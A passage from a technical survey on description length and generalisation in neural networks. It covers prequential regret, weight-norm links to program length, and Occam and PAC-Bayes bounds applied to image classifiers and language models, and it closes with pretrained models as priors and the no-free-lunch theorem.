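where Q_preq is the probability that the prequential code gives to the labels. If training uses random bits, the theorem subtracts them from the description length, as in the bits-back argument.

The theorem requires what Yang and colleagues call interpolation-genericity:

Q_θ(Y|X) ≥ T(Y|X,θ).

The left side is the probability that the trained network assigns to its training labels. The right side is the probability of those labels given the inputs and the final parameters, when labels and training follow the process above. The condition can hold if the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many other labellings would have led to the same parameters. It fails if the network underfits, or if the parameters nearly determine the labels. No one can check it directly for a real network.

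The proof for deterministic training is short:

1. The regret is log₂ of Q_θ(Y|X)/Q_preq(Y|X). By the condition, putting T(Y|X,θ) in place of Q_θ(Y|X) cannot increase it.
2. By Bayes' rule, T(Y|X,θ) = P(Y|X)/T(θ|X), because the inputs and labels determine θ.
3. The regret is therefore at least −log₂ T(θ|X) + log₂[P(Y|X)/Q_preq(Y|X)]. The average of the second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

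The condition seems hard to satisfy. Changing one label changes the gradients, so with full-precision weights each labelling probably leads to different parameters. But the condition matters little when the network fits well. The parameters can't contain more information about the labels than the labels themselves do, so the expected prequential length is always at least the right-hand side of the theorem. Without the condition, the inequality can fail by at most the trained network's expected code length for its training labels, which is about 8 bits in the example.

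More seriously, computing T requires knowing the true label distribution. If every photograph has only one possible label, Y never varies, so deterministic training always gives the same parameters and their description length is zero, however complicated the network is. A small value therefore doesn't imply a short program or a large share of the parameter settings.

Yang and colleagues tested whether regret tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. They trained 540 residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size, random seed and training subset. They trained another 99 networks on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, varying depth, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In each case they divided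 the training set into up to 40 blocks of increasing size.

Among networks with a training accuracy above 85% on CIFAR-10, the linear correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92 for both loss and classification errors. The best alternative, which combines the information in the weights with that in the network's internal activations, reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors. Regret had only a small lead in rank correlation with the gap in loss, at 0.88 against 0.85. Its linear correlations on CIFAR-100 were also above 0.9.

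Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any description length. They were small networks with such strong weight decay that their training accuracy stayed below 25%, so they violate the interpolation condition. Regret is negative when encoding the training labels takes more bits with the final network than with the sequence of earlier networks. If the final network in the example needed 0.5 bits per label, its code length would be 400 bits and the regret would be −140 bits.

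The high correlations are weaker evidence about complexity than they seem. The prequential code encodes each block before the network trains on it, so its length per label is an average loss on new data at different stages of training. The last block alone is about an eighth of the training set. Regret subtracts the final training loss from this average, which gives something close to an ordinary estimate of the generalisation gap. This makes regret useful for predicting the gap without a separate test set, much like cross-validation, but it would probably correlate with the gap even if the complexity of the parameters didn't explain the gap.

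### The smallest weights that compute a function

All these lengths belong to particular codes, and the function's shortest program may be far shorter. Musat connects the shortest program to a quantity that training already penalises, the size of the weights. The networks are the looped transformers described earlier, whose weights are multiples of a fixed precision δ. Add up the p-th powers of the weights' sizes and divide by δ^p, with p = 2 for ordinary weight decay. A weight of δ or −δ then counts as 1, and larger weights count for more. Let S(f) be the smallest total with which any such network computes f. The theorem states that

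S(f) ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

The proof needs a translation in each direction between networks and programs. To turn a network into a program, we first delete every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weight. If the network has k non-zero weights, at most about k neurons remain, so each weight matrix has at most about k rows and k columns. The program then lists only the non-zero weights. Recording their values and the number in each row takes a number of bits proportional to k, and recording the column of each weight takes log₂ k bits per weight. Including a fixed program that simulates the transformer, the total is k log₂ k plus a multiple of k, so for large k nearly all the bits record the positions of the weights.

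Musat turns a program into a network by storing the program in the positions of the non-zero weights. Three non-zero entries can be placed in a 4 × 4 grid in 560 ways, so their positions can store nine bits. A b × b grid with k non-zero entries can store at least k log₂(b²/k) bits.

The network also has to read the grid. One group of neurons marks the current row and another marks the current column. On each pass through the loop, the network writes the entry at that position into its context and moves the column marker forward by one. At the end of a row, it also moves the row marker. This reading mechanism needs at most 11b + 10 non-zero weights besides those in the grid. A fixed set of weights that emulates a universal machine then decodes the program and runs it.

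The ratio approaches 1 very slowly. For a program of n = 2^20 bits, about a million, the leading term n/log₂ n is about 52,000 non-zero weights. The proof sets b to n/(log₂ n)² and k to n/log₂(b²/n), both rounded up. At this length, that gives a grid of side 2,622 with about 387,000 non-zero weights, over seven times the leading term. The reader adds at most 28,900 more. Choosing b and k for this length would reduce the total to about 170,000, still more than three times the leading term. Even for a program of 2^100 bits, the proof's value of k is 36% above the leading term.

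The reader's weights matter more when δ is small, since many of them have size 1. With δ = 1/8 and p = 2, each weight of size 1 counts as 64, and together these weights can add about 1.5 million to the total for the million-bit program. The theorem therefore supports a general link between small weights and short programs, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of K for networks of realistic size.

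Musat also shows how strong weight decay must be to find nearly the shortest two-part description. The penalty for each unit of S should be about log₂ of the best achievable total length, or 20 bits for a total of about a million. A rough guess at that length is enough to set the penalty, but the result applies to the best network over all sizes and weights, which training may not find. The result on weight priors showed that the link also doesn't extend easily from the smallest weights to randomly drawn ones.

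### Short descriptions that training misses

Shaw and colleagues designed a code for weights that can exploit any computable regularity. They consider a family of transformers whose time and memory limits can grow. A code for the family is asymptotically optimal if, for every data set, its shortest total description length is at most a constant longer than the shortest for programs within the same limits. The constant must not depend on the data or the limits.

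They proved that such codes exist by compiling a universal machine into a transformer. The program is stored in learned tokens before the input, and the attention and other weights interpret it. A code can then describe all these weights in the same length as the program, up to a constant. In a version that gradient descent can optimise, each group of weights shares a mixture of Gaussians as its P. Weights for unused program positions keep Q equal to P, so they add nothing to the description length, just as padding adds nothing on a universal machine.

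The same network can have different description lengths under different codes. When the weights are quantised and shared across layers, and the program length is chosen to fit, the description length is the program's length plus the logarithm of the maximum program length. If the code always describes every program position, the description length grows with the maximum program length. Using separate weights for each layer makes it grow with the number of layers too.

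To see whether training finds short descriptions, Shaw and colleagues used the parity task, in which a network has to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. They trained transformers from random weights, with and without the description-length penalty, and compared them with one whose weights they had constructed by hand and then trained with the penalty:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy outside the training range |
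|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks fitted the training data perfectly, but only the constructed one also worked on longer sequences. Its description was about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network trained from random weights, so the objective ranked the networks correctly, but the optimiser failed to find the better one. By contrast, the shortest known description in Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment was useless, although the optimiser found it easily.

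Shaw and colleagues studied a smaller network that had to learn the identity function, and traced part of the problem to the shared mixture of Gaussians. The mixture collapsed to a single peak, but the short solution needed several narrow ones. Better optimisers or other codes might avoid this. Until one does, a long description found by training doesn't show that the task has no short solution.

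### Circuit size in ordinary networks

Musat's theorem and the code from Shaw and colleagues both depend on networks that can emulate a universal machine. Most image classifiers can't, because they have a fixed number of layers. For residual networks, *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) replaces program length with circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to approximate a function to within an error ε.

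The relevant norm weights each parameter's size by its effect on the output. In its simplest form it is

R = the sum over parameters of |θᵢ| × (the size of the output's derivative with respect to θᵢ).

If we randomly remove connections and scale up those that remain, a linear approximation suggests that about R²/ε² connections are enough for an error of ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whatever the size of the original network. Jacot makes the argument rigorous with a more complicated norm and turns the pruned network into a circuit. A second construction turns circuits into residual networks.

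Translating a circuit into a network and back can square its size, so a circuit of 1,000 gates might become one of a million. Minimising the norm therefore guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. The norm also measures how smoothly the output changes with the input, which is separate from circuit size.

Circuit size and program length differ most when a short program runs for a long time, because a circuit, like a network with a fixed number of layers, may need separate parts for each pass through a loop. Jacot's result covers functions for which halving the error requires more than four times as many gates. Within this class, the sum of two functions with small circuits also has a small circuit, up to a constant factor. Jacot hopes that this property, a form of convexity, will make it possible to prove that gradient descent finds small circuits,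 a task for which no known method does much better than brute-force search. No one has proved this yet, and the norm in the theorem is not the one that ordinary weight decay penalises.

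## Turning a description length into a bound on error

A network that fits many examples and has a short description is unlikely to have a high error on new data. The proof is short and works for any training method. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the code for describing networks is chosen before anyone looks at the examples.

### Models that fit every example

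Choose a prefix-free code for models, and let L(h) be the number of bits it uses for model h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Draw n examples and pick a small failure probability δ. The Occam bound then follows in four steps:

1. If h has an error above ε, it labels all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. Give each model its own threshold, [L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/n. The probability that h fits every example despite an error above its threshold is at most δ × 2^(−L(h)).
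3. The probability that this happens for at least one model is at most the sum of these probabilities. By the Kraft inequality, the sum is at most δ.
4. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all the examples satisfies

error(h) ≤ [L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / n.

For the 60,000 training images of MNIST and δ = 0.05, a network that fits them all and has a 1,000-bit description has an error of at most 1.2%. If the receiver also needs a 5,000-bit interpreter, L becomes 6,000 and the bound rises to 6.9%. With a description of a million bits, the formula gives 1,155%, which is vacuous. Requiring more confidence raises the bound far less, since lowering δ to one in a million adds only 0.02 percentage points.

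Enlarging the set of possible models also raises the bound only slightly. If all models in a finite set get codewords of equal length, L is the logarithm of the set's size. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of replacing an expert's set of models with a generic one a million times larger, which adds about 20 bits to L. For MNIST, this raises the bound by another 0.02 points.

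Without the approximation in step 1, the bound is 1 − (δ × 2^(−L))^(1/n). If L equals the length of the plain label code, log₂ 10 bits per image, the bound is about 90%, the error of random guessing among ten classes. The bound therefore guarantees a perfectly fitting network lower error than guessing only if the network compresses the labels, with a description at least a few bits shorter than the label code to account for δ.

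### Models that make training errors

When a model mislabels some training examples, Hoeffding's inequality replaces step 1. It limits the probability that a given model's training error is more than t below its true error to e^(−2nt²). The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √([L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n).

For a loss other than the error rate, the square root is multiplied by the size of the loss's range.

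| Description length, with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05 | Bound for a perfect fit | Points added to the training error otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1.2% | 7.6 |
| 6,000 bits | 6.9% | 18.6 |
| 1,000,000 bits | vacuous | vacuous |

The square root makes this version much weaker. Halving the added term takes four times as many examples, whereas halving the perfect-fit bound takes twice as many. Sharper inequalities give bounds between these two, so a network with very few training errors has a tighter bound than the table suggests.

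Any upper bound on description length can stand in for L. Using this approach, Musat derives error bounds from a network's weight norm.

### Replacing one description with the share of all fitting settings

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a distribution Q over models instead of a single model. The learner may choose Q after seeing the data, but must fix the prior P beforehand. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give this standard form:

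average error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2] / (2n − 1)).

The KL divergence here uses natural logarithms. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which takes the place of L(h) ln 2. If Q is spread over many good models, the divergence is smaller, for the same reason that the bits-back code is shorter than a code for one precise set of weights.

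Now let P be the initial distribution over a network's settings, and let F be the set of settings that fit all n examples. Let Q be P restricted to F. Every setting in F is then 1/P(F) times as probable under Q as under P, so the divergence is ln(1/P(F)). A direct argument for this case avoids the square root:

1. A setting with error R fits a random training set with probability (1 − R)^n. Score each setting e^(nR) if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected score is at most 1, because e^(nR)(1 − R)^n is at most 1.
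2. The average score over P therefore also has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Only fitting settings have a non-zero score, so the average score over P is P(F) times the average of e^(nR) over Q.
4. The average of e^(nR) is at least e to the power of n times the average error. Taking logarithms gives

average error under Q ≤ [ln(1/P(F)) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

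This is the Occam bound with L replaced by log₂(1/P(F)), which can be much smaller. Suppose a network has a million one-bit parameters, and 2^999,000 of its 2^1,000,000 settings fit the 60,000 images. Listing the parameters of one setting takes a million bits, so the Occam bound is vacuous. But the share of settings that fit is 2^(−1,000), so log₂(1/P(F)) is only 1,000 bits, and the average error of those settings is at most 1.2%.

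The settings that fit the data need not all compute the same function. If 2^2,000 functions fit, each with a share of 2^(−3,000), then naming one of them takes 3,000 bits and gives a bound of 3.5%. Their combined share is 2^(−1,000), which again gives a bound of 1.2%.

The same argument bounds the error of a single setting drawn at random from F. Allowing a further failure probability γ for the draw adds only ln(1/γ) to the numerator. The bound does not cover a setting found by gradient descent, which might come from a rare, high-error part of F.

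P(F) is hard to compute for a large network, but it can be approximated. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, tested a PAC-Bayes bound based on the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior gives to the training labels. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the bound was tight and correctly ranked two-class versions of three data sets by difficulty.

### Comparison with the bound on log loss

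The mixture inequality limits a Bayesian learner's cumulative log loss without assuming anything about where the data come from. The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds assume independent examples, but they limit the error of a model that has stopped learning.

| Bound | Assumption about the data | What it limits | After a change of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture log loss | None | Total loss of a learner that keeps updating, compared with any member of the mixture | Still holds, but the member must also predict the new data well |
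| Occam | Independent examples from one distribution | Error of one model on new examples from that distribution | No guarantee |
| PAC-Bayes | Independent examples from one distribution | Average error of models drawn from Q on new examples from that distribution | No guarantee |

The bounds are similar when all their assumptions hold. If a 1,000-bit model is always right, a learner that gives it a weight of 2^(−1,000) loses at most 1,000 bits over 60,000 examples, or 0.017 bits per example. The learner gives the true label a probability of one half or less on at most 1,000 examples, or 1.7% of them. The Occam bound limits the error on new examples to 1.2%.

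With independent examples, the log-loss bound also limits the expected loss on new data. If we stop the learner before a randomly chosen example in the sequence, its expected loss on that example is the average loss per example, which is at most 0.017 bits. The learner hasn't seen that example, so it is equivalent to a new one.

Suppose the next 60,000 images come from a different source but the 1,000-bit model still labels them correctly. The learner's total loss over all 120,000 examples is still at most 1,000 bits, though it may make hundreds of confident mistakes right after the switch. The Occam bound gives no information about the new images, since a network with a 1,000-bit description could label every MNIST digit correctly and fail on every digit written in a different style.

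A labelled sample from the new source solves this problem. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) points out that the bound no longer depends on description length if nobody used the new sample to choose the model. With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, however complicated the model is. An ordinary test set therefore usually gives a better guarantee than a description length. Compression bounds are mainly interesting because they connect a network's error to its simplicity and allow all the data to be used for training.

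### Image classifiers

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound on the error of a deep network in 2017, according to Lotfi and colleagues. They optimised a distribution over the weights of a network that sorted MNIST digits into two classes, and proved an error of at most 16.1%.

A year later, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied the Occam approach to networks compressed by a standard procedure. The bounds were only just informative, and the paper calls them far from tight. It estimates that a 30-kilobyte description of an ImageNet classifier with 90% training accuracy would give a sharp bound. With about 1.28 million training images, the square-root formula gives an error of at most 36% for such a network, compared with the 30% test error the paper assumes.

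Lotfi and colleagues came closer with shorter descriptions. They trained each network in a random subspace and rounded its coordinates to a few learned values. The results with priors that used none of the training data were:

| Data set | Best bound before | Description | Bound in 2022 | Description | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, compression only | 46% | 6.23 KB | 11.6% | 0.38 KB | 90% |
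| ImageNet | 96.5% | 358 KB | 93.5% | 46.3 KB | 99.9% |

For CIFAR-10, the bound was 58.2%. Describing the network as a change to one already trained on ImageNet lowered it to 35.1%. Random labels gave a bound of 100%, because any network that fitted them had a description longer than the labels. These guarantees don't require the noise in SGD, since replacing it with gradient descent on the full training set changed the bound only from 11.6% to 11.2% on MNIST, and from 74.7% to 75.3% for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

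*Position* disputes that such bounds explain generalisation. Ordinary networks have almost no training error, while the compressed networks make many training errors, so the bound may measure the compression method more than the original network. At 0.38 KB, a network that fitted all of MNIST would have had a bound of about 3.5%, so the compressed network must have made errors that the original probably didn't. *Position* also found that the KL term hardly changed as the training set grew. This is weaker evidence, because the description of a rule should stop growing once the network has learned the rule.

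Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, addressed this by bounding the original network's error. They trained a second, highly compressible network and bounded its error. They then counted how often the two networks gave different labels on images that neither had trained on. This count needs no correct labels. The original's error is at most the compressed network's error plus the rate of disagreement, with an allowance for sampling. All bounds hold with 99% confidence:

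| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed network: description | 0.04 KB | 0.03 KB |
| Compressed network: test error | 0.89% | 14.95% |
| Compressed network: bound | 2.45% | 20.15% |
| Original network: test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Original network: bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |

A norm-based bound for the same CIFAR-10 network came to 3.8 × 10^21 percent.

The descriptions are tiny because they cover only the changes made after Bazinet and colleagues had trained the compressible network on 20% of the MNIST training set or 50% of the CIFAR-10 set. On CIFAR-10, these changes improved the network marginally, if at all. Lotfi and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2022, when training the prior on part of the data lowered their CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6%. Testing the prior network on the remaining data gave comparable guarantees. In such cases the bound is close to an ordinary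 validation result, and the description length does little to explain why the network generalises. The best bounds in *Bound to Disagree*, 1.79% and 17.36%, came from second networks trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest.

### Language models

Bounding the error on text is difficult because the log loss has no upper limit. A model may give the true next token a probability near zero. Researchers therefore mix the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 10% weight on guessing, no token has a probability below 1 in 500,000, so the loss is at most 13.1 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

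The tokens of a document also depend on each other, so *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples. It reported the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, and covered models with over 800 million parameters. But there are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models' descriptions had to be extremely short, and the compressed model with the best bound generated ungrammatical text.

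Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used an inequality that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. It limits the average loss when we keep the contexts in the evaluated text and draw a new next token for each. They applied it to public models after rounding their weights, which took LLaMA2 down to about two bits per parameter:

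| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Bound on the error of the top next-token guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 9 billion | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 9 billion | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 58.3% |

Random guessing is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. At exactly two bits per parameter, the description length adds about 6 percentage points to the error bound for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 for the largest. The measured errors of the rounded models must therefore be around 40%. The bound gets worse with size only because the description grows faster than the predictions improve.

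To check that the bounds reflected more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues calculated them for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a few preceding ones. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits per token, compared with 7.6 for a compressed GPT-2. Chains that used more preceding tokens had worse bounds because their tables took too many bits to describe.

The guarantee does not extend to new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the guarantee still matters, because many different tokens can follow most contexts, and a model can't predict new tokens by memorising the one that occurred. Their estimate of the bounded quantity also correlated strongly with GPT-2 models' performance on other tasks, though that correlation isn't part of the guarantee.

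Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the inequality. Let C be the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V the vocabulary size. The gap between the expected loss and the training loss is at most

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and a negligible term for δ is included in C. They considered models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At three bits per parameter, C is about 0.1 and the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. The total gap is 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. Guessing costs about 11.

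For Pythia models rounded to four bits per parameter, the bound improved with size because larger models had lower training losses, more consistent losses and smaller rounding errors. The number of bits per training token stayed the same, so the bound's two largest terms did not change.

The requential code of Qiu and colleagues also reduces those terms. It takes about one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and less than that for larger models. By the same formula, going from four bits to one lowers the two largest terms from 2.0 nats to 0.6. The resulting bounds for models with up to billions of parameters were better than those from four-bit rounding, even though Qiu and colleagues assumed for the comparison that rounding did no damage. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, because after that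 the description grew faster than the training loss fell.

Fine-tuning needs a much shorter description because only the change to an existing model has to be described. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by rewarding correct answers. They then transferred what it had learned to a copy with very few adjustable parameters, each rounded to one of five values. Their data sets had between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy, but above the original model's accuracy in all four areas.

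### Mistakes to check for

The most serious mistake is to choose the code after seeing the data. For example, a code chosen after training could give the trained network a one-bit codeword, which would appear to prove an error of at most 0.006% on MNIST. A pretrained model used as the starting point of a description can cause the same problem less obviously. Zhu and colleagues used some data sets that were public before Qwen3.5 was released. If its pretraining included some of those problems, the starting point depends on the sample, and the theorem doesn't apply as stated.

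Leaving choices out of a description also makes it too short, but the effect on the bound varies. Picking the best of 1,000 combinations of architecture and training settings takes 10 bits, which adds 0.01 percentage points to the perfect-fit bound on MNIST. Lotfi and colleagues include these bits in their 2022 bounds. Leaving out a 5,000-bit interpreter lowers the same bound by 5.7 percentage points when the network's description is 1,000 bits long. For a language model with a description of billions of bits, leaving out the interpreter makes no practical difference.

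Many published bounds apply only to a compressed network, not to the original. The LLaMA2 figures are for the rounded models, and those of Qiu and colleagues are for the student, not its teacher. Measuring how much the compressed and original networks disagree can extend a bound to the original. Bazinet and colleagues showed that some four-bit versions of two language models had an error within about 2 points of the original's, although all the models were too large for non-vacuous bounds of their own.

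Some reported description lengths are not the length of an actual code. For example, Finzi and colleagues predicted how bounds would behave for larger models using a heuristic description length, the prequential code length minus the final model's code length for the same data. This heuristic can support such a prediction, but it can't guarantee a bound on any particular model's error.

A measure can correlate with the generalisation gap without bounding it, because a high correlation across hundreds of networks does not limit the error of the next one. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, prequential regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap, but they derive their guarantee separately, from a theorem with its own conditions.

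## Pretrained models as priors, and what justifies a preference for short programs

A receiver who already has a pretrained model can decode messages that would be much too short for anyone else. For this receiver, the relevant complexity of a function f is K(f|w), the length of the shortest program that computes f when it can also read the model's weights w. We can always describe w first and then use it to describe f, so

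K(f) ≤ K(w) + K(f|w) + c,

where c depends only on the reference machine. Pretraining can therefore shorten a function's description by at most about K(w) bits, and it shortens most functions far less. A constant function was short already, and a table of random labels stays as long as it was.

### Thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training only 13 numbers. Fixed random matrices determined the directions in which the weights could change, and the 13 numbers set how far the weights moved. Training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning. The 40.3% and 55.2% figures come from earlier work.

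The gain on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is less certain. Morris and colleagues report a rise from 76% to 91%, but their results table lists 88.2% for the untrained model and 76.0% for a smaller one.

The 13 numbers take 208 bits at 16 bits each. The receiver also needs a program that turns them into new weights. This program includes the seed for the random matrices and is the same for every task. Without the pretrained model, a sender would have to describe all the weights, which would take about 15 billion bits even at two bits per parameter. A much shorter description may exist, but nobody has found one.

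If we draw the 13 numbers uniformly from their 2^208 possible settings, the tuned model's function has a share of at least 2^(−208) of the prior. By the mixture inequality, the total loss of a Bayesian learner with this prior is then at most 208 bits more than the tuned model's. If we instead drew all 7.6 billion parameters uniformly, finding one suitable setting would guarantee a share of only 2^(−122,000,000,000).

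Pretraining probably explains why so few numbers are enough. Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers on GSM8K than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. Larger models also needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. Training the 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions gave 83% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91% when they were trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces a model to store irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas the reward supplies at most one bit per attempt.

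Other experiments support the general finding. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries settings without using gradients. With at most four trained numbers, this search generally matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning across ten models.

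### Rankings that depend on the model

A pretrained model acts like a reference machine with a lot of built-in content, so we should expect which functions are simple to depend on the model. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) tested this in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* by compressing adapters, which are small sets of trained weights that modify a frozen model. They looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement in loss on new data. For the same three data sets, the file sizes differed across seven base models, and the order of the data sets by file size also changed from model to model.

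These sizes are upper bounds that depend on the compression method. Near one bit per value, one method reproduced the adapter's weights slightly more accurately than another but kept only 3% of the improvement, while the other kept 86%. A change to the weights that looks small can therefore greatly alter the function the model computes.

Compression sometimes improved an adapter. David and colleagues trained one on problems with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. This lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%, and heavy compression then raised it to 82.9%. Scaling down an uncompressed part of the update also recovered most of the accuracy, so the shorter description may not be what caused the improvement.

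### Eliciting and teaching

Two models can perform equally badly on a task when one of them needs only a hint and the other has to learn the task from the beginning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call these cases elicitation and teaching. They propose to distinguish them by

excess description length = prequential code length − n × the final model's average loss on new data,

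where n is the number of training examples. Prequential regret subtracts the final model's loss on the training data instead. In the earlier example, the prequential code took 260 bits for 800 labels. If the final network's loss on new labels is 0.08 bits each, the excess is 260 − 64 = 196 bits.

On average, the excess equals n times the amount by which the final model's expected loss is below the average loss during the first pass through the data. For random labels, it is zero if the learner keeps giving every label equal probability, and it can be negative if the learner memorises the labels and becomes overconfident.

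A few examples can be enough for elicitation because pretraining leaves few plausible behaviours. Given "What is 2 + 2?", the model might answer "4" or describe the question as a simple addition problem, and one example shows which kind of answer is wanted. If the model assigns a probability of 1/8 to each of eight behaviours, identifying the right one takes three bits.

In companion experiments, Donoway and colleagues found that the excess per example fell steadily with more data when they elicited an ability, but rose at first when they taught a new one. Adapters began to underperform full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trained parameter for elicitation, and above one bit for teaching. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand, such as multiplication in another notation, turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of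 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* similarly reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

The excess depends on the training procedure as well as the function. If a slow optimiser and a fast one end with the same model, the slow one has a larger excess, although K(f|w) is the same for both. The excess also gives little weight to rare inputs. A rule that saves one bit on one input in a thousand lowers the average loss by only 0.001 bits, however important those inputs are.

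### Training on random programs

Pretraining data help to determine which functions become cheap to describe, so one could try to choose data that give a network something close to the Solomonoff prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, did this with synthetic data:

1. Generate random programs, run each for a limited time and record its output.
2. Train a network to predict each symbol of the outputs from the symbols before it.
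3. Fix the weights and give the network new sequences, so that it can learn about each one only from the symbols it has seen so far.

If the sequences come from a mixture of programs, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian mixture with the same weights. A network that minimises this loss therefore has to imitate a time-limited Solomonoff predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried several architectures, including transformers, and found that what the networks learned from random programs transferred to other kinds of sequences. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by letting the program generator evolve along with the network.

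Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the synthetic data alone cannot explain why these networks succeed on new sequences. Many functions fit the training sequences but behave arbitrarily on all others. Training avoided those functions, so the architecture or the optimiser must already have favoured functions that generalise.

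### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem behind this point can be proved by counting alone. Suppose a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and we have seen its values at m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions agree with the observations. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each of the k outputs, so the observations alone do not favour any prediction.

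Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions that map the numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers. We observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). There are 19^16 functions that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19^15 of them give each possible value of f(0). A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all functions therefore still gives every value a probability of 1/19.

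The natural guess is f(x) = x, so f(0) = 0. But the function

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with every result replaced by its remainder on division by 19, also fits the observations and gives f(0) = 9. We may feel that the cubic is a contrived choice from a large class, while x belongs to the small class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members. But the cubic also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀.

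Bounds that depend only on the size of a class treat these two classes alike. Both are small enough to limit overfitting, but a class can predict well only if it contains a good approximation to the true function. If the true function is x, no member of the cubic class agrees with it at more than three of the 19 inputs. The Occam bound has the same limitation, since it holds whether the code gives short codewords to the cubics or to the lines.

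### Evidence that real data are simple

Real data do not look like uniform draws from all possible functions. Random labels almost never compress, whereas Blier and Ollivier's best prequential code shortened the MNIST labels to about a fiftieth of their uncompressed length.

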